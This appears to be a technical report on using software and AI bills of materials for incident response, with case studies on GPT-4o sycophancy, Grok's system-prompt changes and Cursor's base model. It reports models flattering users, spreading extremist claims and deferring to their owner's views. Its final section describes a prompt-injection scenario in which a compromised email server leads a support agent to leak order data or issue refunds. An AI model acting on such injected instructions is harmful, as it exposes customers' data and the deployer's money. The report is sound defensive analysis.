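Lock files also leave out code that programmers copy into a project by hand. Cdxgen looks for such code by searching for file names that contain a version number, and in one project it found a copy of the web library jQuery this way. It gives these guesses its lowest confidence score because the method sometimes reports a comment as a component. Following the lock-file proposal strictly would mean discarding these guesses, even though an uncertain lead is usually more useful to a responder than no lead.

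The proposal is a good starting point. A company that saves its lock files and checks how its tool treats development dependencies will probably have a far better inventory than one that relies on project files. But the company shouldn't use lock files as its only source, particularly for older programs or those with a lot of copied code.

### What the 2026 baseline requires

The original 2021 US baseline had seven fields: the component's supplier, name, version, other identifiers and dependency relationships, and the SBOM's author and date. In July 2026, CISA and its partners raised the number to 17. The baseline is voluntary, and CISA recommends that buyers write its terms into their contracts.

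Three of the ten new fields describe components: the licence, the hash, and the hash algorithm. The other seven describe the SBOM itself: its version, the author's digital signature, the name and version of both the data format and the tool, and the "generation context", meaning whether the tool ran before, during or after the build.

The tool and context fields help a reader judge what is missing from an inventory. If an SBOM for a JavaScript program lists Syft as the tool and "before build" as the context, a reader who knows the results above can suspect that it omits development dependencies. Without those fields, the same SBOM could be a complete list for a small program or a partial list for a large one. In the tests by Prado and colleagues, only cdxgen filled in the generation context.

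The new baseline also requires an SBOM to list all components, including transitive dependencies at any depth, whereas the 2021 version required only those a program uses directly. Under the 2021 version, an SBOM could meet the standard and still omit a vulnerable transitive dependency, so responders could not safely conclude from a component's absence from the list that the program was unaffected.

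SBOM authors must now distinguish information they don't know from information they are withholding. Suppose the retailer's email vendor leaves out the version of a compression library. If the entry is marked "unknown", the vendor has to investigate before it can answer, whereas if it is marked "withheld", the vendor already has the answer and the retailer can demand it in an emergency. CISA expects authors to have a process for handling requests for withheld security-related information, and says that buyers may consider an SBOM incomplete if it withholds essential data.

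This rule helps only with components the author knows about. If a tool fails to detect a component, the SBOM has no entry to mark "unknown".

An inventory's fields can be well filled because the difficult cases were left out. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) examined GitHub's SBOMs for 10,000 projects in ten languages and found that every transitive dependency listed had a version. When a component has no version, GitHub's tool leaves out everything beneath it. Only 30% of the Python SBOMs gave versions for all direct dependencies, which suggests that many Python SBOMs are missing whole branches of the dependency tree.

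The same 10,000 SBOMs also failed the old baseline, because none of them listed a supplier for any component. Wang and colleagues found that most of the six tools they studied rarely filled in this field either, though Microsoft's did so for 79% of components on average. CISA has now replaced "supplier" with "producer", the organisation that created the component, because people had used the old term for distributors as well. The new definition is clearer, but the field may be even harder for tools to fill in, since the dependency files they read often don't name the producer.

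Meeting the requirements of the data formats is much easier. All six tools that Wang and colleagues tested supplied every mandatory field. But CycloneDX requires only the format's name and version, so an SBOM that lists no components could pass that check.

CISA's 2026 baseline doesn't cover the accuracy, coverage or completeness of an SBOM, on the grounds that these need different quality measures. A signature shows who signed an SBOM and that nobody has altered it since, so a signed list with half its components missing will still pass verification. Leaving accuracy out of scope is reasonable for a list of fields, but an appendix says that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate" because tools have improved since 2021. CISA cites no measurements for this, and the 2025 results from Wang and colleagues suggest otherwise, at least for free tools that work from source code.

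### Testing an inventory before relying on it

A company can estimate how often its inventories omit a component by inspecting a random sample of the systems that don't list it. If even one of them contains the component, the company can't safely rule out the systems it hasn't inspected. In the earlier example, 60 of 760 such systems contain the component. If responders inspect 20 of them, they have about a 19% chance of finding none of the 60. If they inspect 50, the chance falls to about 1%.

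Running a second SBOM tool takes less work. If two tools each had a recall of 80% and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 4% of the affected systems, or 12 of the 300, but the mistakes are often far from independent. For example, Syft and Trivy both omit development dependencies from npm projects, and both return an empty list when there is no lock file. Combining different methods, such as reading a lock file and analyzing the finished program (binary analysis), is better. CISA likewise suggests binary analysis to find components that an SBOM omits.

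These checks cover software packages, which are only part of an agent. The lock file for the retailer's support agent could list only two of the agent's nine parts, the orchestration library and its transitive dependencies. The order server might have its own lock file. An SBOM tool could score 100% in every test described here and still omit the model and the system prompt.

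## Deciding which matches need action

Suppose a researcher publishes a serious flaw in smallzip, a small program that reads compressed files for the retailer's support agent. The flaw's entry in a vulnerability database lists every smallzip version before 2.5 as affected. The retailer's scanner, which compares inventories with such databases, finds smallzip 2.3 in the agent's SBOM and raises an alert.

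The retailer can't decide from the alert alone whether it needs to act. Someone has to check whether the entry and the inventory refer to the same program, whether version 2.3 has the flaw, and whether an attacker could get the agent to run the faulty code. The retailer can then fix the problem or record why it doesn't need to.

### Names and versions

Vulnerability databases mostly use two naming schemes. The US government's National Vulnerability Database uses one of them, Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), whose names combine a vendor, a product and a version. People choose the official names by hand, so an SBOM tool may have to guess whether smallzip's vendor is "smallzip", "smallzip_project" or its author's surname. If it guesses wrong, the scanner can miss the flaw.

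A tool can build a Package URL automatically from the registry and package name. For example, pkg:pypi/smallzip@2.3 identifies only the Python package, whereas a search for "smallzip" would also match a JavaScript package with the same name. But Package URLs only cover software distributed by a package manager, not hardware or copied source code. They also treat the version as plain text, so each scanner needs its own rule for ordering versions. If a flaw was fixed in 2.5, a scanner that sorts versions as text would place 2.10 before 2.5 and wrongly flag it as vulnerable.

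*A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues, 2025) tested seven scanners on 16 small SBOMs with known correct results. When an SBOM identified a vulnerable component only by its CPE, only Dependency-Track found the vulnerability. Snyk warned that it hadn't checked the component. The other five reported nothing, the same output they would give if the component had no known vulnerabilities. One of these, FOSSA, displayed the component on screen without checking it.

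Two other scanners, Grype and dep-scan, ignored the version inside the Package URL and skipped the component if a separate, optional version field was empty. The test files were artificial, and some developers have since fixed the bugs. But the same conditions occur in practice. Rosso and colleagues examined four SBOMs that commercial providers had made for a large European company and found over 100 components with no identifier, although the SBOMs contained everything needed to construct one.

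A company can test its own scanner in the same way, by adding a component with a known flaw to a test SBOM and seeing whether an alert appears. This test won't show which flaws are missing from the scanner's database. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined 250 security advisories on GitHub that had no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a flaw. For 172 of them, the researchers found no good reason for the omission. Databases that copy their entries from the National Vulnerability Database have no entries for flaws without a CVE number.

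### How far scanners agree

Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), in *Vexed by VEX Tools*, ran seven tools on 48 container images, which package a program with the software it needs to run. The tools reported between 191 and 18,680 vulnerabilities. Trivy and Grype, the two most similar tools, shared 69% of their combined findings, and no finding appeared in all seven reports.

Some of this disagreement is only about names. GitHub, the National Vulnerability Database and Snyk each have their own identifier for the same flaw in Jinja, a Python library, and the study counted these as different findings. But when the researchers compared only findings with CVE numbers, the two tools that agreed most did so on only 76%. The choice of database seems to matter more. Across pairs of tools, the overlap in their databases correlated with the overlap in their results at 0.88. There were only 21 pairs,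 though, and tools that share databases may be alike in other ways.

Both the inventory and the database affect which vulnerabilities a tool reports. Churakova and colleagues found that the tools disagreed even when they read the same SBOM, but they go too far in saying this rules out SBOM quality as the explanation. In their own results, Trivy's findings from scanning an image directly overlapped by only 55% with its findings from an SBOM it had made of that image. O'Donoghue (2024), in *Using Software Bill of Materials for Software Supply Chain Security*, also found that the vulnerabilities reported for the same software changed with the SBOM's format and the tool that made it. When Zhou and colleagues started from lock files, Trivy and Grype agreed almost perfectly.

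### Alerts about code that never runs

Two scanners can agree and both be wrong about the danger. Zhou and colleagues checked this by hand in 16 open-source projects, four each in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP. For each language, they chose three projects with close to the median number of alerts and one at random. They then looked in each project for the faulty code and for anything that used it.

Of 113 alerts, only 9 were real, so 92% were false alarms. In 12 of the 16 projects, every alert was false. This was mainly because scanners check which version of a library is present but not which parts of it the project uses. For example, ten alerts were for flaws in activesupport, a large Ruby library. Nearly all of these flaws involved attacks over the web and were in modules the project never loaded.

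The percentage is uncertain because the sample is small, a single library can produce ten alerts, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed unusual ways to exploit a flaw. A company's agents may also differ from these projects. Still, the estimate would have to be very wrong for most alerts to be worth acting on.

Reachability analysis is meant to remove such false alarms by searching the function calls that start in the application's own code for a path to the faulty function. Suppose the flaw in smallzip is in the function that opens password-protected archives, and the agent's web package uses smallzip only to unpack ordinary web pages. The analysis would find no path, and the retailer could set the alert aside.

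This kind of analysis cut the 113 alerts to 42 and kept all 9 real ones, so it removed 71 of the 104 false alarms, or 68%. (The paper gives 61.9%, which doesn't match its counts.) Of the remaining alerts, 79% were false. An application can call a faulty function without giving an attacker any way to exploit it.

Zhou and colleagues also automated a simpler check that looked for the faulty functions in the finished program. For 12 projects in the Go language, it reduced 121 alerts to 31. This was possible because Go's vulnerability database lists those functions in machine-readable form, while most other advisories mention them only in prose, if at all. The researchers don't report checking the 90 discarded alerts by hand, so some may have been real.

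Reachability analysis is riskier for agents than for most software because it can miss code that a program loads or selects while running. The study excluded such cases. An agent's orchestration library often selects a tool by looking up the name the model outputs, so an analysis of the code might find no path to the refund function even though the model can call it.

Practitioners are also wary of reachability tools. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion in which 12 participants from six US government agencies described two stories about these tools, one that they are doing well and the other "how much do you want to bet" that they are.

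### What false alarms cost

Zhou and colleagues didn't time their checks, so estimating staff hours means assuming how long it takes to check an alert. If a company with many agents gets 300 alerts and the proportions from the 16 projects apply, 276 would be false and 24 real. Reachability analysis would leave about 112 alerts to check.

| Time per alert | Hours to check all 300 | Hours spent on false alarms | Hours to check the 112 left after analysis |
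|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50 | 46 | 19 |
| 30 minutes | 150 | 138 | 56 |
| 2 hours | 600 | 552 | 224 |

If each match takes 30 minutes to check, the analysis saves 94 hours, minus the time to set it up and run it. Whether that's worthwhile depends on how often the analysis discards a real flaw. It discarded none of the nine real flaws in the study, but nine is too few to show that such errors are rare.

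The company can also upgrade without first checking whether the flaw matters. If installing smallzip 2.5 takes ten minutes and automatic tests can confirm that the agent still works, upgrading takes less work than checking. Careful checking is worthwhile when no fix exists, when the upgrade might break something, or when the company has to wait for another project to release the fix.

### Taking the supplier's word

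For the email server, the retailer needs the vendor to investigate and publish the answer. In a VEX statement, the vendor names the product and the flaw, and gives a status such as "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". If the vendor has 500 customers and each would have spent half an hour on the question, one statement could save them 250 hours.

A useful statement also gives a reason. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents make these judgements, includes a case where the flaw CVE-2024-7254 doesn't affect the Java project Apache Dubbo because the faulty module isn't among the dependencies the project actually uses. Another engineer can check that reason, but couldn't check a bare "not affected".

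The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a machine-readable format for full security advisories, which can include VEX statements, fixes and temporary protections. VEX statements can also be written in OpenVEX or CycloneDX, but many scanners can't use them. When Rosso and colleagues attached a CycloneDX statement that should have suppressed an alert, only Dependency-Track suppressed it, and only after an extra manual step.

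Suppliers publish VEX statements unevenly. GCVE's *VEX records*, a public collection, held about 222,000 records in July 2026, including many from Red Hat and Microsoft. Microsoft adopted CSAF for all its CVEs in 2024 and later began adding VEX statements (Microsoft, 2025). Yet Rosso and colleagues found no CycloneDX VEX statements in a collection of over 78,000 public SBOMs, although suppliers may publish them separately from their SBOMs. *Signal in the Noise* (2026), from the open-source security group OpenSSF, describes VEX as "more like a promise than a practice". None of these sources gives the share of suppliers that publish VEX statements.

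Hamer and colleagues report that companies don't write VEX statements unless told to, partly because information about vulnerabilities can expose them to legal liability. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, doesn't require these statements, according to *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025).

Vendors that do publish these statements have an incentive to write "not affected", since they then don't have to produce a fix. Participants in an earlier government meeting raised this concern in *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (2025). They wanted audits and a public record of statements that turned out to be wrong, so that buyers could learn which suppliers to trust. This seems sensible, because a retailer now has little way to tell a careful vendor from one that marks everything "not affected".

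Even an honest statement may not apply to every customer. The email vendor might correctly write that its product is unaffected because it doesn't open password-protected archives by default. If the retailer has turned that feature on, the statement is wrong for the retailer.

### When the faulty part is a model or a prompt

Suppose the address leaked because of the instruction hidden in a product manual. Every library is up to date, so the scanner raises no alert. A vulnerability database can list a fault in a product built around a model, such as a missing approval check, but a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions is much harder to describe in an entry.

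| What an entry must state | Flaw in smallzip | Model obeys hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| What has the flaw | One package | A model combined with a prompt, tools and documents |
| Which versions | Everything before 2.5 | Hard to state if the provider can change a hosted model without changing its name |
| How to confirm it | An input that triggers it every time | Many attempts and a success rate |
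| What counts as fixed | Version 2.5 | A lower success rate on the attacks that someone tried |

A "not affected" claim is hard to support by testing when an attack works only some of the time. If an attack works 2% of the time, a tester who tries it 50 times has about a 36% chance of never seeing it work. The harm also depends on the deployer. If two retailers used the same model, only the one whose agent can email strangers would leak addresses this way. A shared entry could still warn both, but each would have to work out its own status.

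A prompt is harder still to put in a shared database. If the retailer's system prompt contains a badly worded rule about refunds, the retailer should record the fault in its own records, since no other company uses that prompt and needs a warning. The exception is a prompt template that a supplier distributes to many customers, which could have a name and version like any other package.

*Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating advisories from an AIBOM and a record of what the agent's software did while running. The system first records hashes of the model files, the prompt versions, the tool addresses and the security settings. It then runs the agent and logs its network connections, tool calls and loaded libraries. It marks a flaw "affected" only if the vulnerable component is present, the agent used it, and the security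 settings would allow the attack. Finally, it writes a signed CSAF advisory and repeats the run to check that it gets the same result.

For example, a tool might use a web library with a flaw that attackers can exploit only through an outgoing connection. The system marks the agent "not affected" if the network blocks such connections and "affected" if the agent makes outside requests.

The researchers tested this on about 10,000 component entries, 38% of them synthetic. Precision rose from 71% when only matching components to vulnerabilities to 96% with the full system, and recall (the share of exploitable flaws found) rose from 88% to 92%. But the "correct" answers came from the system's own rules about what counts as exploitable, so these scores show only that it applies its rules consistently. Attackers might still succeed against the agents it cleared. The researchers acknowledge that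 they had no independent set of answers.

The treatment of missing evidence is more worrying. When the logs were incomplete, the rules leaned towards "not affected", which Radanliev and colleagues call a "reliable safety floor". This is the wrong default for security, because an agent might not use its email tool for months, until a hidden instruction triggers it, and the logs from those months would count as evidence that a flaw in the tool was harmless. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026), which describes a similar system, handles this better by marking inconclusive cases "under investigation".

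The proposal doesn't supply the missing entry for model behaviour either. Its inventory includes models and prompts, but it matches them only to ordinary software flaws, such as a bug in the program that serves the model. It leaves out poisoned training data unless the system can observe the effects at runtime, and it leaves manipulation through prompts to future work. If the support agent leaked an address because of a sentence in a product manual, the system could produce a correct, signed advisory for every library without warning about the leak.

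## Identifying the model, its version and its instructions

If the support agent emailed a shopper's address to a stranger and none of its libraries was at fault, responders will next suspect the model and its instructions. They need to know whether either one changed before the leak, and whether other agents use the same model. The retailer's inventory lists only the model's name and producer, so responders can't learn either of these things from it.

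The Institute for Security and Technology warns against identifying a model by name alone, because organisations reuse and abbreviate model names. It proposes that an AIBOM also record the model's version, a hash or similar check, the organisation that originally trained it, and its lineage (the earlier models it was built from). A company that rents its model can fill in few of these fields without the provider's help.

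### Why a name isn't enough

Say the retailer's provider sells a model called Clerk. Providers often offer both an alias, such as "clerk", which they move to newer versions, and a dated version, such as "clerk-2026-03-02", which should stay the same. If the retailer uses the alias and the provider moves it on Monday, a model that the retailer never tested may have caused Tuesday's leak, and the retailer's own records would not show the change.

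Without a notice from the provider, the retailer can only detect the new version from the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent has 200 conversations a day and wrongly grants a refund in 1% of them, and the new version doubles this to 2%, raising the expected number of mistakes from two a day to four. The old version would still make four or more on about one day in seven, so one such day is weak evidence of a change. Over five days, the retailer should expect 20 mistakes from the new version and 10 from the old one, and the old version would make 20 or more in only about one in 300 five-day periods. The retailer therefore needs about five days, with someone checking every refund, to detect a change that the provider could have announced in one line.

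Some providers also use a program that routes each request to one of several models. It might send simple questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, or switch models when the servers are busy. Two shoppers who write in the same minute could get answers from different models. A version number for the whole product wouldn't identify which model answered, so the provider would have to attach the model's version to each reply.

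Names are least informative when a company builds on somebody else's model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download it. A company can then fine-tune the model, or train it further on the company's own examples, and sell the result under a new name. The new model may inherit faults from the original. Further training changes the files and therefore the hash, so a hash won't reveal the connection, and the company that fine-tuned the model has to disclose which one it started from.

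### Comparing the remedies

| Disclosure | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated version | Which version the retailer asked for | Whether the provider changed other software or instructions around the model |
| Change notice | When a new fault could have started | What the change did, if the notice is vague |
| Hash of open weights | Whether two copies are identical | Which earlier model a fine-tuned copy came from |
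| Provider's signed statement | What the provider claimed, in a form it can't easily deny later | Whether the claim is true |

Dated versions and change notices would probably help responders most, and they are easy for providers to supply. If the retailer chooses a dated version, which is called "pinning", it avoids unexpected faults from updates but also misses repairs, and it has to retest the agent whenever the provider retires that version.

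The signed statement is for hosted models, whose files the retailer can't hash. In the Agent Bill of Materials, a proposed inventory format for agents, Chu suggests that the provider issue a certificate linking a model's name to a specific version of its service. This would work like the certificates browsers use to check that a web address belongs to the right server. Chu argues that companies could then list all of an agent's components even when the model is closed, though they would have to trust the provider. The proposal is still conceptual, and the certificate is an optional field.

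A certificate of this kind would show that the provider offers clerk-2026-03-02 at a certain address, but it wouldn't prove that this version wrote Tuesday's email. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed identity standard, comes closer to proving that. Anyone checking an agent sends a random number and gets back a signed statement of the provider, model, version and time. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old statement as new.

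Better still, the provider could include a signed statement of the model's version with every reply, which the retailer could store with the conversation. The provider could still lie, but a regulator who found the lie would have the provider's signature as evidence. Signing helps more with accountability than with the first hours of incident response, when an unsigned version number would usually be enough.

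### GPT-4o: several models under one name

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The new version was still called GPT-4o. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, so the name alone could refer to at least six versions. Within one week, the name covered several combinations of model and system prompt.

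| Date in April 2025 | What answered ChatGPT users under the name GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Before the 24th | The earlier version, or the new one for a small number of users in a trial |
| 24th–25th | Either version, as OpenAI rolled out the update |
| 26th–27th | The new version |
| Late on the 27th | The new version with a revised system prompt |
| 28th–29th | Either version, as OpenAI reversed the update over about 24 hours |

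A user who complained about a conversation on 24 April couldn't tell from the model's name which version had answered. Even the exact time wouldn't have settled it, because OpenAI was running both versions at the same time.

OpenAI knew which versions it was running, but it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good and users in the trial liked the new model, so it launched the model even though some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. Better disclosure of versions wouldn't have changed that decision.

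OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't announced the update in advance and that its release notes contained too little information. If it had published a notice on 24 April and shown the version beside each conversation, users and researchers could have compared the two versions and ruled out their own prompts as the cause. Their reports might have shortened the roughly three days OpenAI took to revise the system prompt, though there is no way to tell by how much.

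Responsibility was easy to settle because OpenAI had trained the model, was running it and accepted the blame, but a version number alone could not explain the fault. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. One of these changes rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the incident, had said only that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled criticising that first post as "relatively thin" and praised the longer account.

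OpenAI promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, even subtle ones, and to describe their known limitations. The retailer could ask Clerk's provider to make the same promise in its contract.

### What outsiders could learn about Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on the social network X. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, it began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted in May 2025. xAI announced on 16 May that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that mentioned Musk and President Trump spreading misinformation.

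According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, xAI said the person had got around its review process but didn't say who it was. The company began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, and IT-Online quotes its promise that the public could review "every prompt change".

This promise failed within two months. On the night of 7 July, xAI updated some software, and over the next 16 hours Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI later said the update had added outdated instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown* quotes xAI as saying the cause was independent of the underlying model. Both explanations could be true, but Musk's puts more of the responsibility on users, while xAI's puts it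 on the company.

Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that an instruction xAI had blamed was missing from the published prompt history, where outsiders should have been able to check it. The instruction described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended automating the updates. Automation might not have been enough, because software outside the prompt file may have added the instruction. A published prompt is reliable only if it includes all the instructions the model receives.

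The missing line also made it harder to interpret another problem that month. When users asked the newly released Grok 4 about controversial subjects, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions first. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that the published prompt contained no instruction to do this. xAI said the model had concluded that it had no opinions of its own and so looked for its maker's. Willison (2025) linked to the public record of xAI's fix, which added an instruction for Grok to answer from "independent analysis".

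The published prompts were useful here because anyone could see exactly which instructions xAI had changed. But outsiders could rule out a hidden instruction only if the published text was complete, and in the previous incident it hadn't been.

Prompts also explain only part of a model's behaviour. The New York Times tested Grok over the same period and found that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Most of these changes came from short prompt edits such as "be politically incorrect", but Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion.

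For the May incident, the public most needed the record of the change, including the person's role at xAI and how they avoided review. With that, people could have distinguished a rogue employee from a manager who ignored the rules. In July, the complete instructions with the time of each change would have been more useful. Reporters and users could have seen on the first night that xAI had changed Grok's instructions, without waiting for the company to explain.

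### Cursor's undisclosed base model

Anysphere makes Cursor, a coding program whose AI agent writes and edits software. On 19 March 2026, the company released a model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own. *Cursor Caught Using Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2's Base Model* describes how a developer, Fynn So, inspected the requests Cursor was sending and found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

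Cursor's executives confirmed that they had started with Kimi K2.5 and trained it further. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned this at launch. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model through an authorised partnership with Fireworks AI. So the use seems to have been legitimate, but customers learned of it only because an internal identifier happened to be visible.

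Moonshot had an interest in the disclosure because of its licence. In the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user quoted a clause that requires commercial products to display Kimi K2.5's name prominently if they pass 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

Cursor's customers had a more practical reason to want the name. In November 2026, the chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. If someone found this fault in Kimi K2.5, customers who knew that Composer 2 was built on that model would know to test Composer 2 too. They would still need to test it because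 Cursor's extra training might have removed the fault.

The House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee (2026) argue that models are much harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Payments don't help much in tracing models either, because companies can use some of them without paying the developers. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash used Chinese models this way. Airbnb's customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen handled about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts each day.

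DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, but it counted only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. That threshold may be reasonable for measuring commercial dependence, but not for incident response, because a model that costs $4,000 to run could power an agent with access to every customer's address.

The report is a political document by two Republican chairs who want American companies to use American models, and the accounts of the Cursor case don't describe any harm to customers. Still, models derived from another model are equally hard to trace, whatever country the original came from. The report's 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials and a standard for recording where models come from (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

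*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a plan for a much simpler disclosure. To discourage the use of Chinese models, the administration would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use them. This might influence customers, but it wouldn't help a responder much, because a flaw might affect only one model in a large family such as Qwen.

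Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 should have said that the model was "fine-tuned from Kimi K2.5". That would have told customers and investigators where the model came from and publicly credited Moonshot, Kimi's developer. The statement has to name the version of both models because a model's origin can change between releases. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor has begun to train new models from scratch.

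### Whether to publish lineage and prompts

The Institute for Security and Technology acknowledges that many of the largest model developers treat a model's lineage as a trade secret, so this information will often be missing for the most widely used models. It recommends keeping the lineage field and marking the gap as a "known unknown".

Naming a base model can help competitors. A competitor who learned that Cursor had chosen Kimi K2.5 could skip much of the work of comparing open models. But the name wouldn't reveal the examples or training methods that Cursor added, which are probably more valuable. The benefit to customers seems to outweigh this fairly small disadvantage, especially since outsiders may discover the base model anyway.

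Publishing a system prompt can do more harm. If the retailer's prompt tells the agent to accept damage claims under $40 without a photo, fraudsters who read it will start to claim $39. Enforcing the limit in software would stop them from talking the agent into paying more, but it wouldn't stop the $39 claims, so the retailer has a good reason to keep such a rule private.

System prompts can leak even when developers don't disclose them, but leaked text is more useful to attackers than to investigators. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection, includes prompts that people have extracted from OpenAI, Google and xAI models. An attacker can try a leaked prompt and see what works without proving that it is genuine and complete, as an investigator must. When users tried to extract the prompt from Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, Willison couldn't tell whether the odd results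 came from deliberate blocking, a display bug, or a web search that had found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin gave a better argument for openness in a post he later deleted. Willison quotes him as saying that users should be able to see "what it is we're asking Grok to do". This is persuasive for a chatbot that answers political questions for millions of people, because its owner could use the prompt to influence them, but much less so for an agent that handles broken kettles.

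The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight large AI developers that November and found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic's published prompts covered its website and mobile apps but not the service other companies use to build agents, and they left out the descriptions of some tools.

A company can also commit to a prompt without publishing it, by sharing a hash of the text. Chu's specification requires a hash of the system prompt as the agent loads it. If the retailer gave each brand that hash every time the prompt changed, the brands would learn when it changed but not what it contained. After an incident, the retailer could show the text to a regulator, who could check it against the hash. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers already agree to include the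 system prompt in a report to regulators.

The retailer would have to decide how much of the system prompt to hash. Many system prompts include the date or the customer's name, so a hash of the full text would change with almost every conversation. A hash of only the fixed part would stay the same, but it would not cover instructions that other software added later, as may have happened with Grok in July. The retailer could share the hash of the fixed part and keep a private record of the full text the model received in each conversation.

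## Tracing what an agent's tools and permissions let it reach

Suppose the retailer's inventory correctly lists every library, the model's dated version and a hash of the prompt. The email vendor then reports that an attacker has taken over its MCP server. The inventory shows that the support agent uses that server, but not whether the attacker can read old mail, look up orders or pay out refunds, so the retailer can't tell whether to revoke one credential or shut down the whole agent.

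To estimate the damage, a responder needs four facts that an SBOM doesn't record:

- which tools the agent can call
- which credential each tool uses
- what data that credential opens and what actions it allows
- whether a person has to approve any of these steps

Two retailers could have identical inventories but agents with different access. One might have given the email server a credential that can only send mail, while the other's credential can also read the mailbox.

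A permission graph combines these facts. Each agent, tool, credential and data store is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can use or influence the second. A responder can follow the arrows from a compromised part to find everything it can reach. This takes minutes if the graph already exists, and much longer if someone has to collect the facts during the incident.

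### If an attacker takes over the email server

The retailer's graph might contain these links, with some invented details about the mailbox.

| From | To | What the link allows |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Email server | Passing on a recipient and a message |
| Email server | Email credential | Using the credential at any time, with or without the agent |
| Email credential | Support mailbox | Sending to any address; reading three years of old mail |
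| Email server | Support agent | Returning text, which the orchestration library adds to the conversation |
| Support agent | Order server | Looking up any order; requesting a refund |
| Order server | Order credential | Reading all orders; refunding up to $100 without approval |

The attacker can read every message the agent sends from now on, including shoppers' names and order details. With the email credential, the attacker can also read three years of complaints or send fake refund notices from the retailer's address, without involving the agent.

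The attacker can also manipulate the model, because the server's replies become part of the agent's conversation. A reply might include a delivery error and an instruction to look up the shopper's other orders and send those too. If the model complies, the attacker gets order data without holding the order credential. The attacker could use the same method to trigger refunds. If the agent sends an email in each of its 200 daily conversations, and the order server allows one refund per conversation, the retailer could lose up to $20,000 a day. The real loss would probably be much lower, because the model wouldn't follow many of these instructions, but a responder can't assume that it followed none.

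These indirect paths are easy to miss in a list of tools. *MCP Pitfall Lab* proposes an inventory that marks each tool as a source, a sink or both. A source brings information into the conversation, and a sink sends information out or acts on it. Here, the email server is both.

The responder should first revoke the email credential in the email system. Removing the server from the agent's settings would stop new messages from reaching the attacker, but the vendor's copy of the credential would still work. The responder should then disconnect the server, which closes the path through the model. The order credential can wait unless the two servers share it, because the email server never held it. Someone then has to search the old mail for passwords and other secrets, since each could let the attacker into another system.

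The attacker's reach depends on how the retailer set up the permissions.

| Setup | Old mail | New messages | Order records | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed if the model complies | Up to $100 each if the model complies |
| An employee approves every refund | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed if the model complies | Only if the employee is also fooled |
| Email credential can only send | Safe | Exposed | Exposed if the model complies | Up to $100 each if the model complies |

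Requiring approval for refunds protects the retailer's money but not its customers' data. If the retailer could make only one of these changes, the send-only credential would probably prevent more harm.

How well the approval step protects orders also depends on which program enforces it. If the orchestration library asks an employee and then calls the order server, an attacker who controls the library can skip the question, though one who controls only the email server can't. The retailer should therefore enforce approval in the order server, which the attacker would have to take over separately.

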